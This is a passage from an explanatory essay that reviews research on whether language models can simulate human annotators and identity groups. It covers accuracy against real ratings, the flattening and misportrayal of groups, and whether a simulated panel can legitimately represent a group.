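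Ratings from randomly chosen group members have no bias or shared error, but a single yes or no is a very noisy estimate of the percentage who would say yes. If the group is evenly split, one rating has a variance of 0.25, so the average of *k* ratings has an expected squared error of 0.25/*k*. A model whose estimate is off by 0.2 (20 percentage points) has a squared error of 0.04, about the same as the average of six members' ratings (0.25/6 ≈ 0.042). If 90% of the group agree, one rating has a variance of only 0.09, so the same model error is about the same as that of an average of two ratings.

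The researchers tested people and models on 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people in the US rated each comment for themselves, and the share of each group who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" was the group mean. Other people and several language models then estimated these shares without seeing the ratings. For all three groups, one estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one from a person, even a person estimating the views of their own group. People tended to underestimate how many members would rate a comment as toxic. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

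That would save a developer money, but it isn't a high standard of accuracy. On a comment that splits women 80–20, an average of three to five ratings is typically off by 18 to 23 percentage points. This error could easily hide a 20-point gap between two groups. Changing the model also reversed the result, so a developer can't assume that a given model will do better than people.

Further training seems to make a model's estimates more consistent but more biased. When estimating women's judgements, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B had a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.033 for the base model. Its average bias was 0.098, compared with 0.009 for the base model. A developer could reduce the base model's noise by averaging many estimates, but this would not remove the instruction-tuned model's bias. The base model may still be badly wrong about particular comments, because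 overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average bias.

People did worse when they estimated the views of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers suggest that two errors reinforce each other. In their example, a man estimating how women would judge a comment about harassment may know few of the women it would bother most, and may also judge by his own higher tolerance. If each error lowers his estimate by 0.1, the total error is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the sum of the two separate squares. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the two errors separately. Accuracy also dropped most when women estimated men's judgements, the reverse of the researchers' example.

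### Narrow groups and differences between groups

Models do not have this disadvantage with either gender, but they do worse on narrow or rare groups. *From Fallback to Frontline* also had models estimate how groups would rate the safety of the DICES conversations. All 16 models in one comparison became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial and age groups.

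Some of this increase may come from the benchmark, because the "true" average for a narrow group in DICES is calculated from only a few people's ratings. If five members of an evenly split group rate a conversation, chance adds 0.05 to the expected squared error of even a perfect estimate. With 25 members, it adds 0.01. But many models became more accurate as the target narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men, and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. The researchers suggest that these young men may be well represented in the models' training text. A developer therefore can't judge an estimate's reliability just by counting the features that define the group.

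A model can also estimate each group's average fairly well without capturing how the groups differ. If men and non-binary people agree about most comments, giving both groups the same estimate produces only small errors. To check for this, the researchers calculated the difference between two groups' real averages on each comment and correlated it with the difference between the estimates. A model whose estimates don't depend on the group would score zero.

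For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people estimated their own group's judgements, but between 0.05 and 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, and GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. Only GPT-5.1 at low to moderate reasoning settings did about as well as people. For women and men, the best models scored slightly higher than people estimating their own group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

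So even the models that estimate averages well may capture little of what distinguishes a rare group. People's 0.31 is also low, since it means their estimates accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the real differences. Part of the problem is again the benchmark, which has only about 15 non-binary annotators per comment. If half of all non-binary people would call a comment toxic, the average of 15 ratings will typically be off by 13 percentage points.

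### The spread

With more than two possible answers, the average no longer determines the spread. The way researchers ask a model for the spread makes a large difference, according to Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They compared three methods:

- The model states the distribution outright, for example that 25% of Democrats would choose A and 45% would choose C.
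- The model writes 30 answers in a row, as if 30 members of the group were replying.
- The researchers read off the model's probabilities for the possible answers.

The questions came from US and international opinion surveys and a new survey about books. The researchers measured error by *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted shares. If a group splits 50–30–20 and the model predicts 70–20–10, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so 20% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution.

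| Model | States the distribution | Writes 30 answers | Next-answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Giving every answer an equal share would have produced an error of 0.363. All three models had a lower error when they stated the distribution, but the probabilities that GPT-4 and Llama assigned to the answers had a much higher one. The researchers showed why with a simpler test, in which they told models how often a biased coin would land on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from the stated odds. Instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, even when they can describe a more even split.

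This matters for earlier work on demographic prompting, because Santurkar and colleagues, among others, measured models' opinions from these probabilities. A poor score may mean that the model hasn't learned the group's views, or only that its probabilities don't reflect what it has learned. A simple rescaling that makes the probabilities less extreme halved GPT-4's error to 0.273, but reduced Llama's only to 0.469.

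The models were also less accurate when they wrote 30 answers than when they stated the distribution, with an error 21% higher for GPT-4 and 44% higher for Opus. Some of the extra error comes from the small sample, because even 30 random answers from the real group would be off by 0.115 on average. That may explain much of GPT-4's gap, but probably not all of Opus's. A developer who needs simulated answers could ask the model for the distribution and draw answers from it with a random number generator.

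Stated distributions can still be wrong. On the US opinion and book surveys, GPT-4's error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people guessing the same distributions. Meister and colleagues don't consider this impressive, because people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of political opponents. When models wrote book survey answers for simulated Democrats, 25% of the answers were "very likely" to read a book and 13% were "very unlikely". The real figures were 12% and 33%.

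Giving the models a group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error and improved the results of every model except GPT-3.5. This suggests that the models lacked information about the group that a demographic label didn't supply. But the best results then require real answers from the group.

### Individual members

Predicting what a particular person would say is harder still, and common measures of accuracy can hide how badly a model does it. If most people give similar answers to a question, a model can score well by predicting the average answer for everyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether language models did any better than that. The study used four public datasets of answers to surveys and social science experiments, along with the simulated answers or models that earlier researchers had released.

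They also measured how well the models predicted each person's *deviation*, the difference between that person's answer and the average answer to the same question. If the average is 3 and someone answers 5, the deviation is +2. The last column gives the squared correlation between the real and predicted deviations. It is 0% if the model can't tell people apart.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of predicting the average | Deviations explained |
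|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, 18 studies with the same pool of people | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a long survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, a US political survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Predicting the average was more accurate than the simulation in all four datasets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because calculating the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which the simulation is supposed to make unnecessary. A model can also be less accurate because its average is wrong, even if it can distinguish between individuals. The low figures in the last column are therefore stronger evidence that the models mostly can't distinguish between individuals.

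More information about each person helped only a little. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the deviations with an empty profile, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys, including personality and cognitive tests. When the researchers swapped predictions between participants, the 4.44% fell to almost nothing, so the model was using information specific to each person. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1.

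People answer inconsistently, so no model could explain all the deviations. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used these repeated answers to estimate that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable, and therefore predictable, while the rest was noise. The model explained 5.3% of the variation in this dataset, less than a tenth of the stable part.

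Only 6.4 of those 61.2 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The other 54.8 points came from people's stable reactions to particular questions. The model recovered only about a tenth of those, while participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Toxicity ratings may be somewhat easier to predict, because raters make the same kind of judgement about every item and some consistently rate comments higher than others do.

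A method can also improve the spread while making predictions of the average and of individuals worse. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question were 63% as spread out as people's. Fine-tuning the model on participants' earlier answers to other questions raised this to 93%. But its error in predicting average answers more than doubled, from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100, and it captured less than half as much of people's reactions to particular questions as before. Like Model B, the fine-tuned model produced a realistic range of answers but matched them to the wrong people, and it also got the average wrong.

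### Why an accuracy of 85% can mean so little

The best-known simulation of individuals seems to contradict these results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults and had it answer survey questions as each of them. In the paper's original version, they reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

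The 85% is the share of answers the model got right, divided by people's own consistency. A model can score highly on this measure without knowing anything about the individual. Figures from the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, show this. The last column gives each result after this division.

| Prediction based on | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
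|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer scores 75% by this measure, which leaves 25 points to gain. Simulations based on demographics gain about a twentieth of those points, those based on interviews gain half, and those based on both interviews and survey answers gain two thirds. Demographic profiles mostly produced generic answers. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on them matched a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but matched the person they represented only 61% of the time.

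Interviews did much better, probably because they covered subjects related to the questions. The researchers estimated that interviewees stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone who says they are a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The model had much less relevant information for five economic games, in which people decided how to share or invest real money. Neither interviews nor survey answers made its predictions for these games more accurate, and no simulation did better than predicting the average choice.

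Ahn and colleagues similarly found that the model recovered much more of people's reactions to policies than of their reactions to other questions, although both were about equally stable. Detailed information about a person seems to help when it relates to the question. For a text rating, the relevant information is probably how the person rated similar texts, which fits the earlier finding that past ratings are more useful than demographics. A long interview about someone's life may be of little use for predicting which jokes they find offensive.

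### Why demographics help more with averages

With demographics, the models that Wang and colleagues trained predicted averages better but not individual ratings. The researchers explain this by dividing each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline + group shift + residual

The baseline is how people in general judge the text, the group shift is how the annotator's group differs from that, and the residual is what remains. In the 40–60 example, the baseline is 0.5 and the second group's shift is +0.1. A member of that group who calls the comment toxic has a residual of 0.4, since 1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4. One who calls it harmless has a residual of −0.6. Knowing the group can help predict the shift but not the residual.

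If researchers compare a prediction with the average of *n* people's ratings, and people's residuals are independent, the expected squared error is the square of the model's error in predicting the true average, plus σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the residuals. In the example, σ² is 0.24. For one member, someone who ignores the group and predicts 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. Predicting 0.6 reduces this to 0.24, an improvement of only 4%. For the average of 24 members, the residual part falls to 0.24/24 = 0.01, so knowing the group halves the error, from 0.02 to 0.01.

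Wang and colleagues also prompted nine language models, without training them on the task, to predict offensiveness and safety ratings from D3CODE, POPQUORN and DICES. The models judged each text with no demographics, with the annotator's demographics, or with the annotator's demographics and an instruction to reason about how those demographics might affect the rating.

| What the models predicted | No profile | Demographics | Demographics and reasoning |
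|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings (accuracy, where guessing gives 50%) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| A group's average (squared error) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| The average over all annotators (squared error) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The gains appear where the theory predicts, but the comparison probably exaggerates them. Without profiles, a model receives the same prompt for every annotator of a text, so it should give the same answer each time, making its predicted average either 0 or 1. If 40% of annotators call a text offensive and the model answers "no" for all of them, the squared error is 0.16. Profiles make the answers vary, and if 30% become "yes", the error falls to 0.01. The error could fall this way even if the researchers gave the profiles to the wrong annotators. This effect might also explain why the largest gain was in the average over all annotators, where differences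 between groups should partly cancel. Repeating the test with shuffled or meaningless profiles would show how much the demographics contributed.

When models reasoned about the profile, they could partly predict which groups tend to give higher ratings overall, which is some evidence of a real effect. They were much worse at predicting which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently. Even for the largest of these differences, their accuracy in predicting the direction was less than four percentage points above chance.

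The models also estimated directly what share of a broad population would find each text offensive. Even without a profile, these estimates had a squared error of 0.065, about half the 0.128 from averaging simulated individuals' answers. Meister and colleagues found the same advantage for direct estimates with survey questions.

### Whether reasoning helps

Wang and colleagues concluded that models use demographics better when they reason about them first, but *From Fallback to Frontline* found that reasoning often made estimates less accurate. The two studies tested different kinds of reasoning, which probably explains most of the conflict.

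The models in *From Fallback to Frontline* used their built-in reasoning modes, in which they write out their thoughts freely before answering. Some of them stopped estimating what the group would say and started deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which the paper calls *criterion drift*. For example, Qwen3 32B had to estimate what percentage of non-binary people would find it toxic to call all men trash. It reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and answered 42%, but the real figure was 89%.

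Criterion drift sometimes reduced the error. On average, 63% of non-binary annotators called a comment toxic. Qwen3 8B estimated 79% without reasoning, so its estimates became more accurate when reasoning lowered them. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano already estimated about 60%, so the same change made their estimates less accurate.

Wang and colleagues instead had the models follow fixed steps: summarize the text, name any social norm it might violate, estimate how a broad population would judge it, and only then consider whether the annotator's group would differ. The prompt stated that "no difference" was often the right answer and included an instruction not to infer an opinion from an identity. These steps keep the models focused on what people would say, which should make criterion drift less likely. The researchers also turned off the built-in reasoning mode for every model except the largest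 Qwen model.

Their comparison tests the effect of adding a step about the group. The models went through the first three steps in every condition, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning is better than answering immediately. For the prompted models, the added step slightly improved the average over all annotators but not the groups' own averages. The gain was clearer for the models the researchers had trained on the task.

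Wang and colleagues also tried free-form reasoning. When GPT-4o mini had the annotator's demographics and estimated what share of people would find a text offensive, reasoning raised the squared error of its individual estimates from 0.063 to 0.090. But when the researchers averaged its estimates over all the annotators of a text, reasoning lowered the error from 0.047 to 0.040. In this case reasoning seems to have added mostly noise, which averaging can remove, unlike the bias that criterion drift causes.

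## How simulated voices misportray and flatten groups

A language model can write a whole answer in the voice of a group member as well as give a rating, and companies already sell simulated people for testing products. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people. The models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members, and their answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In rating tasks, however, the paper found no sign that the models resembled outsiders more than members.

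### Three failures and their proposed causes

*Misportrayal* occurs when a simulated group member sounds more like outsiders' idea of the group than like its members. The proposed cause is that training text rarely comes with information about its author. A blind person may review a restaurant without mentioning being blind, and a sighted person may well have written an article that contains the words "a blind person". A prompt that names a group therefore steers the model towards text about the group, much of it written by outsiders.

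*Flattening* means that simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute it to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. If 70% of a group's members would mention discrimination when describing their lives, a model that has learned only the typical answer will include it in almost every description it generates.

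This explanation seems incomplete, because the usual training loss rewards a model for matching the real frequencies. A base model that matched them perfectly and sampled its words in proportion would mention discrimination in 70% of its answers. Some of the flattening therefore probably comes from instruction tuning. All four models in the experiment had some form of instruction tuning, so the results can't separate the two causes.

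*Essentialism* is the belief that an identity is fixed and makes the people who share it inherently different from others. In simulated voices, the problem starts with the prompt, because anyone who asks for a Black woman's reply to a question that has little to do with race or gender has already assumed that race and gender matter. When GPT-4 responded to a friend's post about moving to a new planet, its replies as a Black woman included "Hey sis", while its replies as a White man included "Hey buddy".

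Earlier studies had found related problems. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defined a *caricature* as a simulation that differs recognizably from a generic answer (individuation) and dwells on the identity at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). It found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political or marginalized groups, or wrote about general, uncontroversial topics. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) found that the words that set apart models' descriptions of people who weren't white or weren't male often exoticized those people. The 2024 study added large-scale comparisons with what people in each group write.

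### Comparing models with members and imitators

The study covered 16 identities in the US, defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 people from outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. Each gave 100 answers to every question after being told to speak from the perspective of, for example, a non-binary person living in America.

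The nine questions fell into four types:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Life as a member of the group | 1 | What is it like to be a woman in American society today? |
| Political opinion | 2 | What are your thoughts on immigration? |
| Annotation | 3 | Is this post toxic, and why? |
| Generating varied ideas | 3 | What harm could come from an app for renting personalities? |

For each identity, the researchers chose the political topics on which the relevant groups had differed most in a real survey. In the annotation task, participants of different races explained whether three posts were toxic, while women, men and non-binary people rewrote three complaints in a positive way.

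The researchers first deleted phrases that named the identity from the answers. They then measured in six ways whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations. Two measures compared the words used, and two used embeddings to compare meaning. The last two compared five-point ratings of qualities such as how hard the answer made life sound. Participants rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

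Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about life in the group and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the imitations.

| Simulated person | Life in the group (of 24) | Political opinion (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

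On the political questions, simulated women also sounded more like imitations in 26 of 48 comparisons, and simulated members of Generation Z did in 27 of 48. Writing as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" in one answer about immigration.

The researchers suggest that misportrayal is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom mention that they are white, but other people do. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This explanation fits the results, although the researchers proposed it after seeing them.

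The high counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. All 24 comparisons for White people concern one question and reuse the same 200 human answers. They show that the result doesn't depend on one measure or model, but it could change with the question, as the much lower count for political opinion shows. For many groups, members' answers also didn't differ significantly from outsiders' imitations, so it may not mean much that the models' answers were closer to the imitations. That difference was clearer for Black people and Black women, who are not among the groups the models misportrayed most consistently.

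Some participants probably used chatbots, which would make their answers resemble the models'. After reading eight sets of answers, one of the researchers estimated that eight of the 100 people imitating women had used chatbots, and none of the women had. For the non-binary group, the estimates were six of the imitators and two of the non-binary participants. These numbers are too small to explain most of the effect.

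A bigger uncertainty is why the models resembled the imitators. Neither an outsider nor a model has personal experience of belonging to the group, so both have to write something general. The models' answers might therefore be closer to the imitations than to members' own answers, even if group members had written all the training text about the group.

### No misportrayal in the rating tasks

The effect disappeared in the annotation tasks, where giving a model an identity hardly changed its answers. Group members' answers also differed least from outsiders' imitations in these tasks. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson conclude that replacing people with models is likely to do less harm here than in the other tasks, and may be acceptable when a dataset would be too expensive to label by hand.

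That doesn't show that the models could predict how each group would judge a post. If members and outsiders give nearly the same answers, a model can't be much closer to one group than to the other. The test also used only three posts for toxicity, and neither annotation task included people with impaired vision. Models can still get a group's ratings wrong, such as by exaggerating how offensive Black annotators find comments.

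Flattening did appear in these tasks, as it did for the questions about life and politics. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers placed 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on the five-point scale, the answers typically covered only three positions. The models' accounts of non-binary life, for example, often described the same difficulty, that other people ignore one's pronouns. Non-binary participants wrote about using more than one set of pronouns, or about who "qualifies" as non-binary in other people's eyes.

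Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also flattened groups, even though its developer had removed moralizing answers from its training data. Training models to avoid offence therefore can't be the only cause of flattening.

### Names, randomness and other personas

The researchers tried a different remedy for each failure. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. Names often appear next to text their owners wrote, so a name might lead the model to draw on group members' own words. Answers under the Black names were often closer to what Black participants had written, though they didn't fully match, and Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. White names helped less. These results give some support to the idea that authorship matters, but a name can't indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, two of the groups the models misportrayed most.

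Lutz and colleagues also found that names and an interview format each reduced stereotyping in newer open models. They had models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to produce the least varied descriptions and the most words that set them apart from male or white personas. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' answers weren't, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. The test didn't compare the descriptions with real people's self-descriptions. It also used ten names per group, so some of the benefit of names may come from varying the prompt.

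Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried to reduce flattening by raising GPT-4's *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. At 1.4, up from the default of 1, the answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's did, but only because they had become partly gibberish. They were still less varied than people's answers on the other three measures. In a smaller check, the researchers added a reminder to the prompt that the identity was only one part of the person, but this made little difference.

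The last remedy was to drop demographic identities. Developers sometimes use them just to get a wider range of ideas, for example when looking for ways a product could go wrong. For that purpose, the researchers compared them with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short biographies that mentioned things like a pet or a favourite meal. No model needed demographic identities to produce its widest range of answers. The biographies worked best for three of the four models, partly because their details turned up in the answers and counted as variety. This remedy works well for brainstorming, but developers can't use it to learn what a particular group thinks.

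### Whether newer models do better

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that newer models won't easily solve these problems as long as developers train them on online text with the same kind of loss function. They leave open whether other methods would, such as training on text linked to its author's identity. Later studies have mostly measured stereotypes and variety without collecting outsiders' imitations, so they test the claim about flattening better than the claim about misportrayal.

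Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, come closest to testing misportrayal. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write social media posts as people with disabilities, including blindness, and compared these posts with Reddit posts by people with disabilities. The simulated posts were far more positive and often left out hardship. Some of this difference may arise because people often go to Reddit for support when things are going badly. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that personas based on religion, gender and politics in Bangladesh performed much worse than real people and scored lower for credibility and empathy.

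*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on variety from much stronger models. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person's second answer from their first answer and a profile. The models mostly gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. They also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and disagreed less with one another about which comments were convincing. Adding demographics and personality to the profile didn't consistently help.

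Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, describe what looks like the opposite of flattening. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models to simulate answers to a US survey and an international one, then measured how much of the variance group membership explained. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. This was an extreme case, as the median increase across questions was only about 3 to 14 percentage points when the models gave single answers. But the larger model in each family had the larger median increase in both surveys.

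The two findings are compatible, because flattening within groups makes group membership look more important. Suppose two equal groups average 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, and the variance within each is 1. Membership then explains 0.01 of the total variance of 1.01, or about 1%. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the variance within each group to 0.04, membership explains 0.01 of 0.05, or 20%. Flattening can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues also found that the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large.

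Instruction tuning seems to make personas more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and gender, added details such as education and decision-making style, and measured the average distance between personas in the models' internal representations. As the profiles grew, the distance shrank by 59% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and by about 35% in its base model. It shrank by 55% in the instruction-tuned version of a Llama model with 90 billion parameters and by 29% in the base version. This supports the idea that later training contributes to flattening, although similar internal representations don't always produce similar answers.

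The same researchers found that richer profiles could make predictions worse. Simulated people with only an age and gender correctly predicted whether companies' social media posts would do well 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% to 52.7% for those with detailed customer profiles. By contrast, *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of personality scores closer to that of real people, and blamed most reported failures on profiles with too little detail. The source of the detail may matter. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas became more positive as models wrote more of the details, often using words such as "love" and "proud".

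Giving a model details about a real person doesn't necessarily make its answers as varied as people's. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people and models inkblots and abstract art and asked what came to mind. GPT-4o mini's answers were much less varied than people's. When the researchers gave the model one participant's answers to three images and asked for that person's answer to a fourth, its answers became somewhat more varied, but still less so than people's.

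The inkblot responses also differed depending on whether the model spoke as a group member or described the group. When GPT-4o mini answered as a Republican or a Democrat, a classifier identified the party 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance. When it predicted what Republicans and Democrats would see, the classifier was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for people's predictions. But the classifier was also GPT-4o mini, which may have recognized its own stereotypes. With Llama as the classifier, accuracy was 83.8% for GPT-4o mini's predictions and 57.4% for people's, so this doesn't fully explain the gap.

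*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between personas in a rating task. The researchers used a small Qwen model to simulate 1,200 people with 24 different profiles, and had them judge the mood of 50 photographs, mostly of city scenes. Simulated people with the same profile usually agreed, which is unsurprising because the temperature was set to 0.1, leaving little randomness in the output. The profile explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and gender made no measurable difference. These small effects could be realistic, since demographics often explain little of the disagreement among real annotators.

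However, the profiles made the ratings more extreme. About 78% of the model's ratings with a profile were at an end of the scale, compared with about 65% of its ratings without one and 35% of the human ratings. Five runs without a profile matched the annotators at least as well as the 1,200 simulated people did, although the small advantage could be due to chance, since there were only 50 photographs.

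## Whether a simulated perspective can represent a real group

Even if developers eventually remove the stereotypes from simulated group members and restore the variety they lack, a group could still reasonably deny that the simulation represents it, because "representative" has two meanings. A sample is representative if it resembles a population. A member of parliament is a representative because voters chose that person to act for them, whether or not the member resembles them. Accuracy tests can show that a model's ratings resemble a group's, but not that the model, or the company that runs it, is entitled to speak for the group.

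### Resembling a group and acting for it

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin analysed both meanings in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished four views of representation. Each raises a different question about a simulated panel:

| View | Question | Answer for a simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Does the panel resemble the group? | Researchers can test this against members' ratings |
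| Symbolic | Do members accept the panel as standing for them? | Researchers would have to ask the members |
| Substantive | Does the panel advance the group's interests? | This depends on what the owner does with the ratings |
| Formalistic | Did members authorize the panel, and can they hold it to account? | Usually not |

Descriptive and symbolic representation are ways of *standing for* a group, while substantive representation means *acting for* it. Research on simulated annotators is almost entirely about descriptive representation.

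Human annotators rarely act on behalf of their groups either. A Black woman who rates comments for a company has no mandate from other Black women, but she does have the authority to give her own judgement. A company that simulates her rating is guessing what that judgement would be.

Resemblance can still make someone a better representative. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Jane Mansbridge answers with a qualified yes. She describes four situations in which disadvantaged groups benefit from representatives who share their identity:

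- Members distrust outsiders too much to talk to them openly.
- The group's interests on an issue are still unformed, so a representative has to work out a position from experience.
- Other people have long treated the group as unfit to govern.
- Past discrimination has made members doubt that an institution is legitimate.

A simulation might help a little with distrust if its training text includes what the group's members write to one another. It is least useful when the group's interests are unformed, because the relevant text doesn't exist yet. A simulated Black woman on a panel is no evidence that Black women can govern or that the institution lets them.

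Linda Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) considers people who speak for groups they don't belong to. Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones often reinforce the inequality between them. But she rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, since it would excuse them from helping anyone else. Instead, she asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and its likely effect.

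The speaker in a simulated perspective is the company that writes the prompt and uses the answer. If the company announces that its simulated blind users found no problem with a product, it is making a claim about blind people, and Alcoff's questions apply to it.

### A simulator that is never wrong

A simulator that correctly predicted how every member of a group would rate every comment would leave no objection based on accuracy. Existing models fall far short of this. A platform with such a simulator would never need to ask members for a rating, but it could still lack several things that asking them provides.

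One concern is whether the group's members have consented. Consent matters less for predicting a group's average view than for predicting the view of an identifiable person, because journalists and marketers routinely estimate what groups think without permission. It matters more if members would object to the purpose, for example if a government wanted the predictions to help it censor the group's forums.

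Group members also lose the power to refuse when a simulator replaces them. An annotator who finds a task degrading can skip it, complain, quit or talk to a journalist. A simulator might predict that 80% of annotators would walk out, but the work would continue anyway.

People sometimes change their minds when they talk to one another. Suppose 60% of a group's members would call a comment toxic today, but only 45% would after an hour's discussion. A more powerful simulator might predict both figures. The platform would then have to choose between the group's current view and the view it would reach after discussion. If the platform keeps the comment because of the second figure, 60% of the group will still object, and nobody will have heard the arguments that would have persuaded some of them.

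Accountability is harder to simulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction in Mansbridge's later work between accountability as explaining one's actions and accountability as facing punishment for them. A language model can write an explanation, though it may not describe what produced the rating, and the group cannot vote the model out. Only the owner can be accountable in either sense, so it matters if an owner blames the panel.

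Finally, the owner chose the question. Members might want a comment to carry a warning label rather than be removed or left as it is, or they might want the platform to stop recommending such comments to them. A perfect prediction of their answer to "Is this toxic?" wouldn't reveal these preferences.

How much these things matter depends on the use:

| Use | What the perfect simulator would settle | What would still matter |
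|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Which comments members find toxic | Appeals, and a say in the rules |
| Safety test | Which of a chatbot's answers members would call unsafe | A say in which dangers to test for |
| Survey | What share would choose each answer | Consent, and the chance to raise other concerns |
| Public decision | How everyone would vote today | All five |

Nobody needs to deliberate about each of the million comments a routine filter handles, but group members need a way to challenge the filter and change the policy behind it. For a safety test, members need to be involved mainly at the start, when they can influence what it covers. If a company tests its chatbot only for insults, even perfect ratings won't show that the chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in the group's dialect.

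A survey that only estimates a percentage would lose the least if simulated answers replaced real ones. A vote on a public decision is supposed to give people power as well as find out what they want. A government that cancelled an election because it could predict every ballot would take that power away, even if it installed the candidate who would have won.

### Simulations that people control

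Some proposals restore part of what is missing by giving each person control of their own simulation. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes that every citizen have an AI agent that votes on legislation according to its owner's preferences. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people, and acknowledges the "legitimacy gap" that arises when representatives decide for others.

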